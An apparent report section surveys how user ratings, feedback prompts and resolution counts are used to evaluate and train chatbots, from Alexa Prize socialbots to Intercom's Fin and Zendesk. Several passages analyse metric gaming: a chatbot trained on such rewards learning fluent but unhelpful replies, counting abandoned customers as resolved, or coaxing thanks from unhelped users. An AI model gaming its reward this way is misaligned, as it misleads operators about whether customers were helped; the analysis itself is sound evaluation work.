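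Two other researchers at Amazon did run a direct test. Deng and Murari (2021), in *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*, randomly divided 50,000 customers of a voice assistant, which they don't name, into two groups. One group sometimes heard a feedback question, after fewer than 1% of its requests, and the other never did. The researchers compared the groups after three, six and eight weeks. At eight weeks the results were:

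| Measure | Difference in the group never asked | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per customer | −0.09% | 0.76 |
| Days of use | −0.15% | 0.29 |
| Return the next day | −0.20% | 0.26 |
| Unprompted complaints | −0.38% | 0.58 |
| Satisfaction score from sentiment analysis | −0.01% | 0.068 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if asking had no effect. If the questions drove people away, the group that never heard them should have used the assistant more, but it used it very slightly less. Only one of the 15 comparisons across the three periods reached the usual threshold of 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. That was a 0.02% difference in the satisfaction score at three weeks, in favour of the customers who were asked.

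This is good evidence that occasional questions do little harm on average. Taken at face value, the first row of the table rules out a fall in conversations of more than about half a percent. But the average includes many people who heard few questions or none. A customer who made 30 requests a week would have heard at most two or three questions in eight weeks. If only a tenth of the customers had heard one, an average fall of half a percent could reflect a 5% fall among them. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if an assistant asked several times a day.

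Deng and Murari wanted to know how often an assistant can ask for feedback. They analyzed a month of ordinary records, with more than 34,000 requests after which the assistant had asked for it. They feared that frequent questions would annoy customers, so they did not assign customers to different frequencies. They measured the *response rate*, the share of questions that got a usable answer such as yes, no, maybe or a number.

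Active customers hear more questions and may also be more willing to answer, so simply comparing customers who heard many questions with those who heard few would be misleading. The researchers therefore used *double machine learning*. One model uses the kind of request, the device, the time and how much the customer uses the assistant to predict whether the customer will answer. A second model uses the same information to predict how many questions the customer hears in a week. The researchers subtract each prediction from the actual value and use a third model to estimate the relationship between the remainders. If customers who heard more questions than predicted also answered less than predicted, frequent questions probably put them off.

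The response rate rose at first as customers were asked more questions. Deng and Murari suggest that a few repetitions teach people how to answer. The rate began to fall at about three questions a week among the least active customers and after five among the most active. Customers answered yes-or-no questions more often than requests for a rating, and answered less often at night and at weekends.

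These results are weaker evidence than the experiment. The method can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. It could also miss the strongest reactions, because customers who stop using the assistant after two questions are never asked a fourth. A low response rate doesn't prove annoyance either, because someone who asks for the time at night may have gone back to sleep. Deng and Murari defend the response rate as a measure of customers' experience partly on the grounds that it was low where interruptions were common, but they count "stop" as a failure to answer, so the two measures overlap by definition.

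### When people want to teach the system

Shah, Hakkani-Tür and Heck argue in *Interactive reinforcement learning for task-oriented dialogue management* (2016) that users are usually willing to give feedback on a system's actions if the system then visibly improves.

Their method needs little feedback to change what a system does. A user marks an action as right (+1) or wrong (−1) in a particular situation, and the system adds up the marks to get a total, δ. It then estimates the probability that the action is the best one as

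P = Cᵟ/(Cᵟ + (1 − C)ᵟ)

where C is the probability that a mark is correct. If C is 0.8, one positive mark gives 0.80, two give 0.94, and a positive and a negative mark cancel out to 0.50. The system multiplies this probability by the one its existing policy assigns to the action. Suppose the policy would offer a restaurant with probability 0.6 and ask another question with probability 0.4. A single negative mark on the offer changes the weights to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the system now offers a restaurant only 38% of the time.

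Shah and colleagues found that this method taught a system new behaviour faster than treating the marks as rewards. But simulated users held the conversations and a program gave the marks, so the experiment could not test whether real people are willing to give marks.

Experiments in which people trained a program to play Tetris give this idea mixed support. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), told 27 students that the program was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often. In a second experiment, the program was designed to choose worse moves when feedback became less frequent, which increased feedback overall. People seem to have responded to the program's mistakes more than to the prospect of improving it.

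Showing people how the program was improving worked better. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues added a chart of the program's past and current scores to the training screen. In their study of 51 people, those who saw the chart trained the program for longer and gave more feedback than those who didn't, and the program played better. A different chart, which showed how uncertain the program was about each move, drew the most feedback but made the program play worse, so the amount of feedback is a poor measure of its value.

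All these people had agreed to train a program and could watch it learn within minutes. An Alexa user who says no doesn't get a better answer, and because Alexa asks the question only once in 10,000 requests, the user has almost no chance of noticing any later improvement. The Tetris results suggest that users might answer more willingly if Alexa tried again after a no, but neither Park and colleagues nor Deng and Murari tested this.

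People give little feedback partly because it is hard to give, as well as because they are annoyed or indifferent. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and grouped the obstacles to giving feedback into common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with six aids to overcome these obstacles. Twenty people completed the same set of tasks with both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the new interface. Alexa's question avoids some of the difficulty because it needs only a yes or no, but Amazon can't tell from a no whether Alexa misheard the request, misunderstood it or gave the wrong answer.

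## Star ratings after Alexa Prize conversations

Amazon also asked Alexa users to rate whole conversations. Between 2016 and 2023 it held five rounds of the Alexa Prize contest for *socialbots*, chatbots that talk about films, sport or anything else the user brings up. Socialbots have no task to complete, so the university teams that built them relied on users' ratings and behaviour rather than task success.

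### The question and the prize

When a user said "Alexa, let's chat", Alexa picked one of the competing bots at random and didn't reveal who had built it. The user could stop at any time, after which Alexa asked for a rating from 1 to 5 stars. *Alexa Prize* (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) gives the wording as "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" This differs slightly from asking about satisfaction, since someone can enjoy a conversation without wanting another.

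Amazon's goal was a bot that could keep a conversation going for 20 minutes and earn an average of 4 stars. In the first contest, Amazon chose two of the three finalists solely by users' average ratings. It chose the third using scores from more than a thousand employees, measures such as conversation length, and a review of the teams' papers. Judges decided the winner at the final, where three invited guests talked to each bot while five others listened and scored. The University of Washington's Sounding Board won with 3.17 stars and an average conversation of 10 minutes 22 seconds.

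*Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar process for the 2023 contest. By then, Amazon's main measure of conversation length was the 90th percentile, the duration that only the longest tenth of conversations exceed. Users were not paid for their ratings. The winning team, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $250,000 (*UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards*, 2023).

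### The missing ratings

In 2021, Walker and colleagues studied about 32,000 rated conversations with Athena, a finalist from the University of California, Santa Cruz. The mean rating was 3.7, but only about 20% of users left one. If all the others would have given 1 star, the true mean was

0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.54

and if they would all have given 5 stars, it was

0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.74

The ratings alone therefore leave a range of 3.2 stars on a scale that spans only 4, and only a higher response rate would narrow it. *Sounding Board* (2018) reports that users rated 43% of the bot's conversations in one month, with a mean of 3.65, which gives a range from 2.14 to 4.42. The 43% figure excludes conversations of fewer than three turns, many of which users had started by accident.

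The real error is probably much smaller than these limits, which assume that every silent user holds the same extreme opinion. Many people must skip the question for reasons unrelated to the bot, such as thinking that "stop" has already ended the conversation. With 80% of ratings missing, the error is 0.8 times the difference between the average opinions of silent users and raters. Ratings from other groups of Alexa users give a rough idea of how large that difference might be. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 3.0 for all users in the first contest, 2.8 for those who had talked to the same bot at least twice, and 2.4 for recruits whom Amazon had asked to judge how engaging the bots were. If silent Athena users differed from raters by 0.6 stars, the largest gap between these groups, the true mean would lie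 between about 3.2 and 4.2. This range is only a guess, because all three averages come from people who did leave ratings.

Researchers also decide which ratings to count. Walker and colleagues found 5,000 conversations containing only Athena's greeting, all rated 1. They excluded every conversation of fewer than five exchanges (one user utterance and one reply each) because those users had heard too little to judge. Excluding them is reasonable for people who opened the socialbot by accident, but it also removes anyone who disliked Athena immediately. If the mean of 3.7 leaves out the 5,000 greetings, including them would lower it to about 3.3.

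### Length and satisfaction

The correlation between rating and length was 0.134, so a linear relationship with length explains 1.8% (0.134²) of the variance in ratings. The standard deviation was 1.36 stars for ratings and about 20 exchanges for length. A linear fit would therefore predict that a conversation 20 exchanges longer than average scores only 0.134 × 1.36 = 0.18 stars higher.

Studies of two other bots found almost the same correlation. *Automatically Predicting User Ratings for Conversational Systems* (Cervone, Gambi and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.133 for Roving Mind, the University of Trento's bot. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports 0.11 for Heriot-Watt University's Alana and concludes that there was no relationship. With more than 100,000 rated conversations, a correlation of 0.11 is too large to be chance, but it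 explains only 1.2% of the variance.

Two examples in Walker and colleagues' paper show that conversations of the same length can get very different ratings. Athena's conversations with two students each lasted 41 exchanges. One student talked happily about comic books and gave 5 stars. The other twice answered "i don't care" while Athena kept talking about films, and gave 1 star. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a paper on Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, suggests that long conversations may also not earn high ratings because the bot has limited material and users lose interest when it stops being new.

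Walker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that conversation length may be a more reliable training target than ratings. They argue that users are volunteers who talk at length only if they are engaged. They also found length easier to predict, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.865, compared with 0.136 for ratings.

Conversation length is easy to predict, but that doesn't make it a measure of satisfaction. Systems already record the length of every conversation, and a transcript reveals it. The researchers tried to hide it from their models by supplying only medians and shares, such as the share of the user's utterances that were compliments. But a share can still reveal length. One compliment in 10 exchanges is 10%, and one in 50 is 2%, so a flexible model can learn that a very small share above zero means a long conversation. This could explain why, with features that any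 bot could supply, a linear model reached an R² of only 0.18, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.86. Real but complicated patterns in users' behaviour could also produce this gap. The researchers removed some features to check for leaks and the fit changed little, but the remaining shares could still have revealed the length.

A forecast of conversation length would be more useful early on, while the bot can still change its behaviour, but it is also harder to make then. After 10 exchanges, the best model explained 28% of the variance in final length, measured in steps of 10 exchanges.

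Walker and colleagues also report that compliments correlate more strongly with conversation length (0.216) than with ratings (0.068). But a longer conversation gives the user more opportunities to say anything, including complaints. In Shalyminov and colleagues' data, length had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of turns containing praise and 0.49 with the number containing criticism. A good measure of satisfaction should fall as criticism increases, but neither length nor ratings did. Ratings had correlations of 0.11 with praise and 0.04 with criticism. Shalyminov and colleagues chose to train Alana to select replies based on length, partly because only about half of their conversations had ratings.

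Conversation length predicts a bot's average rating much better than it predicts the rating of a single conversation. Venkatesh and colleagues compared the bots in the first contest and found a correlation of 0.81 between median duration and average rating. As with the shop's count of rephrased requests, errors about individual users largely cancel out in the averages. With about 15 bots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9. The share of replies that annotators judged incoherent or inappropriate had a slightly stronger correlation with average rating, at −0.88.

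The relationship between ratings and conversation length may not hold from year to year. Johnston and colleagues report that ratings were generally lower in 2023 than in the previous contest, although by the final the longest conversations were at least as long. They attribute the lower ratings to higher expectations among users who had tried chatbots based on large language models.

### How much one rating reveals

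A rating reflects the user's expectations and mood as well as the bot's performance. To see how closely an observer could match users' ratings, Cervone and colleagues asked two experts from their team to re-rate 100 Roving Mind conversations. The experts' scores correlated at 0.705 with each other, but only at 0.538 and 0.401 with the users' ratings. Users chose 1 or 5 more often than the experts, who gave more middling scores.

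The experts' agreement doesn't show that they judged the conversations better than the users did, because the experts shared a professional idea of a good conversation and only the user knew what he or she had wanted from it. Having the same user rate several similar conversations would help separate carelessness from real differences in taste, but only about 5% of Roving Mind's users talked to it more than once.

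Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, made a similar comparison for Gunrock, the 2018 winner. They used 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films, 44% of which users had rated 5 stars. An expert rated 50 of these five-star conversations and gave 27 of them 4 or less. The researchers then had experts choose the better of two conversations. When the users' ratings differed by one star, the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the ratings differed by four stars, they did so 16% of the time.

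Liang and colleagues trained a model on the users' ratings after smoothing them and discarding those they identified as noise. The model agreed with the experts on 89.2% of new pairs, so it predicts the experts' preferences well. The test doesn't show that it predicts users' satisfaction any better, and some of the ratings discarded as noise may have reflected opinions the experts didn't share.

Predicting the users' own ratings has proved much harder. Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations*, used about 13,000 rated conversations with their team's bot from the 2023 contest. Their best system combined four kinds of evidence:

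- the number of turns
- six yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the user was angry or the conversation had gone round in a loop
- the average score from a model that judged each reply in context
- a score for the whole conversation from a language model trained on the ratings

On conversations that the system had not seen, the predictions had a correlation of 0.404 with users' ratings. Earlier attempts had done slightly worse:

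| Study | Rated conversations | Correlation with users' ratings | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues | 60,000 | 0.351 | 12% |
| Cervone and colleagues | 4,967 | 0.303 | 9% |
| Walker and colleagues | 32,235 | 0.370 | 14% |
| Conforto-López and colleagues | 13,000 | 0.404 | 16% |

The studies used different bots and users, so small differences between their results mean little. The best result roughly equals the correlation between users and the less accurate of the two Roving Mind experts, which suggests that transcripts contain only part of what determines a rating. Conforto-López and colleagues could run only language models of up to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Without training on the ratings, their language model reached 0.225 and never gave 5 stars.

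These correlations limit how useful the ratings are for a reward model. Walker and colleagues judged their predictions too inaccurate to fill in scores for the unrated conversations. The predicted score for a single conversation would give a training algorithm little information about whether that user was satisfied.

### Comparing systems with noisy ratings

With enough ratings, even noisy ones can show which of two systems users prefer. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's account of the first contest, reports that the public's ranking of the 15 bots had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by employees who volunteered as judges. The two groups largely agreed on the order of the bots, although the employees' average rating was 20% lower.

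The number of ratings needed to compare two versions of a bot depends on how much individual ratings vary and how small a difference matters. For each version it is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

Here σ² is the variance of the ratings and d is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d. With Athena's variance of 1.85 and a difference of 0.1 stars, n = 2 × 1.85 × 7.84/0.01, or about 2,900 ratings per version. If 20% of users leave a rating, the two versions together need about 29,000 conversations.

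| Difference in stars | Ratings per version | Conversations for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 730 | 7,300 |
| 0.1 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 0.05 | 11,600 | 116,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many ratings. Sounding Board received about 69,000 ratings in a month, so its team could have detected a difference of 0.1 stars in under three days. An online shop whose chatbot holds 1,000 conversations a month would need more than two years to detect the same difference.

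*Athena 2.0* (2021) reports a successful comparison of this kind. One version of Athena averaged 4.02 stars and the other 3.85 (p = 0.007), and the higher-rated version also had longer conversations. If these ratings varied as much as those in Walker and colleagues' data, reaching that p-value would have taken roughly 900 ratings per version.

Comparisons between years are less reliable, because the users and their expectations change too. Average ratings in the semifinals rose from 3.19 in 2018 to 3.47 in 2020. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu et al.) describes how Amazon checked this improvement by continuing to send some users to the 2018 winner, with updated information. In one week after the 2020 contest, the old winner averaged 3.56 and the five new finalists averaged between 3.56 and 3.73, so the best new bot led by only 0.17 stars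 among the same pool of users.

Even comparing two versions at the same time can mislead if the new version changes who leaves a rating, as in the example of Alexa's longer replies. Suppose 80% of users would give either version 4 stars and the rest would give 2, so the true average for both is 3.6. With the old version, 20% of each group leave a rating. The new version says a longer goodbye, and only 14% of the dissatisfied users stay to rate it, while the satisfied users respond at the same rate as before. Its average rises to 3.70 although nobody likes it better, and a test with 2,900 ratings per version would probably show an improvement. The company could get a warning by also comparing overall response rates, which would fall from 20% to 18.8%.

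Differences between generous and harsh raters are easier to remove. Johnston and colleagues compared two bots using only users who had rated both, and counted how many rated each one higher. If the bots were equally good, about half of the users with a preference should favour each one. Out of 100 such users, at least 61 would have to favour the same bot for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. This *sign test* doesn't depend on what a particular user means by 4 stars, but it can use only people who return and happen to get the other bot.

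## End-of-session surveys in commercial products

Companies that offer customer service by chat collect the same kind of rating as the Alexa Prize did. They use it to track quality, compare releases, report to clients, choose conversations for staff to review, and build models that estimate satisfaction. Vendors also record whether the chatbot resolved each case. One vendor, Intercom, charges for resolved cases and also trains its chatbot on this outcome.

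### The customer satisfaction score

The *customer satisfaction score* (CSAT) is usually the percentage of ratings that are 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If 85 of 100 respondents choose 4 or 5, the score is 85%, whether the other 15 all choose 3 or all choose 1. A bad experience can therefore get worse without changing the score.

Few conversations get a rating. Intercom, which makes an AI service agent called Fin, reported in *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* (2025) that surveys followed 39% of its clients' conversations and 21% of the customers who received one answered, so about 8% of conversations had a score. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) found ratings for 537 of 8,880 support conversations (6%) at a consumer-goods company. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) found ratings for 3,911 of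 70,450 conversations (5.6%) at an online fundraising platform that uses Fin. With so many ratings missing, worst-case limits like those for the socialbots would cover nearly the whole scale.

Hong and Potteiger wanted to know how satisfied the customers who left no rating were, so they had the language model GPT-4.1 read every transcript and estimate the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The estimates averaged 3.62 for customers who left a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't. These figures suggest that the survey overstates customers' satisfaction, but the estimates may be less accurate for customers who left no rating. The researchers could check the estimates only against the ratings customers did leave, and the correlation was 0.65. If GPT-4.1 underestimates satisfaction in the kind of conversation that rarely gets a rating, part of the gap comes from that error. Both studies also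 come from Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis.

Intercom reports a similar bias in conversations with human staff, where its own estimates were 13% higher when the customer had answered the survey. It found no such bias in conversations that Fin handled alone. If that is right, comparing a company's staff with its chatbot by CSAT unfairly favors the staff.

### Comparing releases and choosing conversations to review

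*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports satisfaction gains in A/B tests of five support agents at a company with 100 million users, handling subjects such as debt, credit limits and deliveries. The developers used the ratings only to evaluate the agents. They improved the agents' prompts and left fine-tuning with their evaluation method to future work. According to OpenAI, Intercom also used satisfaction for evaluation, comparing it and resolution rates when it moved Fin from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1.

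*CARE* (2026) describes a service agent for problems such as late deliveries and poor food. Its developers compared each new version only with the existing model in the same period, because the mix of customers changed between periods. The latest version scored 5.87 points higher than the existing model on food quality and 3.29 points lower on refunds and compensation, but the developers call differences on single subjects indicative only because they had so few ratings for each. Replacing the existing model completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%, so the ratings served as a check on whether the cheaper model was good enough.

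Detecting a change of 3 percentage points from a CSAT of about 80% requires about 2,800 ratings per version, according to the formula from the socialbot comparisons. If users rate 8% of conversations, the company needs about 35,000 conversations per version for each subject it wants to judge separately.

Managers also use satisfaction scores to decide which conversations to read. Cisco's *Overview of Auto CSAT* describes a product that predicts a score for every contact from the transcript, operational data and survey results. Call centres use the predictions to select calls for auditing, identify training needs and route calls. The survey answers help to judge these conversations, many of which are between people, but are not used to train a chatbot.

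### Replacing the survey with an estimate

Intercom wants clients to stop relying on surveys. Its Customer Experience (CX) Score is a language model's rating of each conversation from 1 to 5. The rating is based on whether the agent resolved every issue, what feelings the customer expressed, and how good the service was in tone, knowledge and speed. The model also writes a short explanation. *How Intercom's CS Team Started using our CX Score to Improve Support* (Sicat, 2025) describes how Intercom's own support team uses the score to improve its work.

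To test the score, Intercom had experienced support agents rate 2,000 conversations. The model's ratings matched theirs with an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.8, so the model judges conversations much as Intercom's support agents do. But across 53 client companies, the CX Score rated conversations handled by Fin higher than the customers did. Intercom suggests that this is because people are prejudiced against bots.

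Hong and Potteiger's work suggests another explanation. They read 83 conversations in which GPT-4.1's estimate differed from the customer's rating by at least two points. The estimate was too high in 39 of them, and in 23 of those the assistant had written fluently and politely without finishing the customer's task. In one, the customer asked where to buy a product, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. GPT-4.1 estimated a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1. If the CX Score has the same weakness, it would overrate any chatbot that writes well, including Fin.

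A new release that writes more smoothly but helps no more people could then get a higher estimated score than the old one. If a company used the estimate as a reward, it would train the chatbot to write more smoothly.

The estimates also miss most unhappy customers. Potteiger used a newer model, GPT-5.4, whose estimates correlated at 0.47 with customers' ratings at the fundraising platform. It flagged about 110 of the 355 conversations rated 3 or below, and roughly half of its flags were correct. A simple label for the tone of the customer's messages found about as many unhappy customers, but only 29% of its flags were correct. Several of the customers the model missed were polite even though their problems had not been solved. One had been charged twice for a donation, got no refund and rated the conversation 1, while the model estimated a 4.

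In *CSAT is dead. Long live CSAT*, Hind accepts that surveys are biased but objects to replacing an industry standard with a score owned by one vendor, Intercom. Hind's company, Lorikeet, competes with Intercom, but the objection has some merit. Intercom sells the agent, designs the score used to evaluate it, and offers that score only to companies that use the agent. Intercom doesn't produce the customers' ratings, so a client that drops the survey loses its only independent check.

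### What "resolved" records

The *resolution rate* is the percentage of conversations that an AI agent resolves without help from a person. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin, so what counts as resolved also determines the bill. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts two kinds of resolution. In a *confirmed resolution*, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an *assumed resolution*, the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, when a company uses Fin with another vendor's software, Intercom counts an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence.

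A customer who gives up without saying so therefore counts as a success. Sher states that the client pays if a frustrated customer just leaves after Fin's answer. Fin should pass customers to a person if it detects frustration, though, and Intercom doesn't charge for this. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but not if the customer phones instead or shops elsewhere. Intercom can even charge after a customer has asked for a person. If the client has set Fin to collect details first and the customer stops replying at that point, the conversation still counts as resolved.

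The two kinds are easy to confuse. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes Fin as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, which contradicts Intercom's own billing rules.

A program can misread even a spoken or written confirmation. *Was that helpful?* (Ribeiro, 2025) explains how Intercom classifies customers' replies and notes that mistakes lead to unfair charges or lost revenue. Intercom compared a small classifier with the larger language model it had been using, treating a third model's judgments as correct. The classifier and the larger model each found about 77% of the negative replies. In one conversation, Intercom's chatbot, Fin, explained that only a person could unlock the customer's card, offered to fetch one, and asked if that was what the customer was looking for. The customer answered "Yes please", and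 the larger model recorded this as praise for the answer.

An invented example shows how resolution can rise while satisfaction falls. Suppose the online shop's chatbot handles 1,000 conversations a month, and the shop then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find:

| What happens | Before | After | Satisfied? | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gets an answer and says thanks | 150 | 150 | Yes | Yes, confirmed |
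| Customer gets an answer and leaves | 350 | 350 | Yes | Yes, assumed |
| Customer gives up and leaves | 100 | 300 | No | Yes, assumed |
| A person takes over and helps | 400 | 200 | Yes | No |

The resolution rate rises from 60% to 80%, and satisfaction falls from 90% to 70%. At $0.99 per resolution, the vendor's income rises from $594 to $792. The shop may also welcome the change, because it saves the cost of 200 conversations with staff. A survey might not reveal the fall in satisfaction. If customers who give up close the window before the question appears, only satisfied customers answer and CSAT stays at 100%.

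Resolution can also understate customer satisfaction. Among the 44 conversations in which GPT-4.1's estimate was at least two points too low, Hong and Potteiger found 29 where the assistant hadn't solved the problem but the customer was content with a clear handover. In one, a customer reported a missing item and gave 5 stars even though the assistant could only take the details. Fin's ordinary resolution count would treat a customer-requested handover as a failure.

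Zendesk, another large vendor, has moved away from charging clients for a resolution just because the customer stopped replying. In Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a 2024 forum thread, one client reported about 1,300 automated resolutions in a month, many of them false, against an allowance of 210. The client expected to pay more than $10,000 extra a year and wanted Zendesk to count only resolutions that customers had confirmed. Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has used a language model to judge, 72 hours after the last message, whether the customer got what they asked for. If so, the case is a "verified resolution" and uses up part of the client's allowance. If not, it is a "contained resolution" and costs nothing. Zendesk shows clients the category of each case and the reason for it.

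This removes the charge for every failure the model recognises. The model will miss some, because a transcript in which the user stops replying without complaint looks much the same whether or not the answer worked. GPT-5.4's estimates at the fundraising platform missed 69% of low ratings, though Zendesk's model may do better because its task is narrower.

### Training on resolution

Intercom earns money from the questions its chatbot resolves and also uses those resolutions to train it. Fergal Reid, the company's chief AI officer, described the method in a 2026 episode of the podcast Chain of Thought. Intercom trained a model to predict whether an answer would resolve the customer's question, and uses the prediction as one part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Other parts are based on length, the use of bullet points, and evaluations by other language models. Intercom trains the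 chatbot offline, so it doesn't change while customers are talking to it. A separate model that finds relevant help articles is trained directly on feedback from customers who said that an answer worked.

In March 2026 Intercom released Fin Apex 1.0, a language model that writes Fin's answers. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained it with reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. The company claims a resolution rate of 73.1%, compared with 71.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the same role. Since many resolutions are assumed, the difference doesn't measure how many more people Fin helped.

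Reid said Intercom must avoid building "a deflection machine", so its A/B tests check both kinds of resolution. Confirmed resolutions run at roughly 30 to 40% of the number of assumed ones, and a new version should raise assumed resolutions without changing that ratio much. In the shop example, this check catches the problem because the ratio falls from 150/450 = 0.33 to 150/650 = 0.23. The confirmed count alone wouldn't show the problem, since it stays at 150. The check would fail if the chatbot learned to draw out a polite "thanks" from people it hadn't helped, because that would raise the confirmed count too.

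Reid reported that slower replies almost always produce more resolutions, including confirmed ones, perhaps because customers think the chatbot has worked harder. A longer answer can therefore appear better only because it took longer to arrive. Intercom found this effect of delay by testing with real customers, and Reid doubted that anyone would have thought to include it in an offline test.

More recently, Intercom has advertised confirmed resolutions alone. *Fin's CX Model Suite* claims 8.6% more of them for Fin Apex 2.0 than for the first version. Confirmed resolutions are a better measure of help than a count that includes silence as a resolution, although Intercom still charges for both kinds.

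### Learning turn scores from session ratings

A session rating arrives too late to help the customer who gives it. In *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, wanted a score after every turn so that a shop could send its few human staff to the least satisfied customers while they were still in the chat. They thought that asking customers for a rating after each reply would spoil the service. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to estimate the turn scores from a single label per session, satisfied or dissatisfied.

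Here the program that learns is the judge. The chatbot stays the same, and an action is a number that the judge assigns to a turn: the change in the customer's satisfaction, Δ. Training works as follows:

1. The program picks one satisfied and one dissatisfied session at random.
2. At each turn, a neural network takes in the words of both sides and a summary of the earlier turns. It also receives the turn number, the customer's apparent intent, whether the customer typed or clicked, and how often other customers had asked the same question that month.
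3. The network produces a mean value μ, and the program draws Δ at random from a normal distribution around μ with a fixed standard deviation σ.
4. The program adds up the changes in each session to get its satisfaction score.
5. The reward r is +1 if the satisfied session has the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. The program gives this reward at the last turn of each session and 0 at every other turn.
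6. The program adjusts the network so that μ for each turn moves in proportion to r(Δ − μ)/σ².

Suppose μ is 0.1 for some turn and the program draws 0.4. μ moves up towards 0.4 if the pair comes out in the right order, and down if it doesn't. The researchers used no discounting, so every turn in the session shares the same +1 or −1. Over many pairs, a kind of turn that occurs mostly in sessions that left users dissatisfied still ends up with a negative value, because negative draws for it more often put the pair in the right order.

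The following session, from the paper, ended with a dissatisfied customer:

| Turn | Customer | Chatbot | Change | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects an order | Asks how it can help | −0.176 | −0.176 |
| 2 | Asks why there was no quick refund | Sends an article about eligibility | +0.250 | 0.074 |
| 3 | Asks for a person | Asks for a description of the problem | −0.861 | −0.787 |
| 4 | Asks for a person again | Suggests other services | −0.598 | −1.385 |

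In another session, a customer with questions about refunds found each article by clicking a suggestion or shortcut. The changes in that session were −0.176, 0.375, 0.522 and 0.365, for a total of 1.086. The customer was satisfied, so the judge ordered this pair correctly and would receive +1.

The data were 1,294 sessions from a commercial customer-service system, 840 satisfied and 454 dissatisfied. The researchers trained on 70% of them and kept 15% for the final test. In that test, a randomly chosen satisfied session scored higher than a randomly chosen dissatisfied one with probability 0.859, where guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out the customer's intent lowered this figure most, to 0.783, and leaving out the typing-or-clicking information lowered it least, to 0.841. With only about 194 test sessions, the margin of error on 0.859 is roughly 0.05 either way, so the smaller of these drops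 could be noise.

The method also beat models trained to predict the label from whole sessions. Its lead grew when the judge had to score the session several turns before the end, while a shop could still send someone to help. Giving every partial conversation its session's label improved the other models, but they still did worse.

These results concern the order of sessions. Nobody asked the customers how they felt at each turn, so the only check on the individual changes is that they look sensible in examples. In the table, the customer asks for a person at turn 3, presumably because the article at turn 2 didn't help, yet turn 2 gets +0.250 and turn 3 gets the decrease. This does little harm when the aim is to find unhappy customers, but if the shop used the changes as rewards for its chatbot, it would encourage the reply that caused the problem. Liang and colleagues left retraining the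 chatbot to future work, so in their study the ratings trained only the judge.

### "How is Claude doing this session?"

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes shows users a survey while they work. They can give a rating or choose "Dismiss". According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records only that response and collects no conversation, code or other session data with it. Anthropic describes the survey as a simple measure of product satisfaction.

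A rating without a transcript can show that users like one release less than another, but it can't show which reply annoyed them. Nor could Anthropic train a reward model on it, since there is no text to learn from. After the rating, a second question may therefore ask whether Anthropic can look at the session's transcript. There are three answers:

- "Yes" uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any helper agents and the raw log of the session. The software removes recognisable passwords for online services (API keys and tokens) but leaves source code and file contents as they are. Anthropic keeps the material for up to six months.
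- "No" sends nothing.
- "Don't ask again" sends nothing and stops this second question in future sessions.

Anthropic rules out training its models on any of these responses, including the transcripts that users agree to share. It therefore uses the rating only to measure Claude Code, and the transcripts can help staff understand what went wrong. The rule covers only what people submit through the survey, so Anthropic may still train on the same coding session if it took place on a Free, Pro or Max account whose owner allows their data to be used to improve models. Answering the survey doesn't change that setting.

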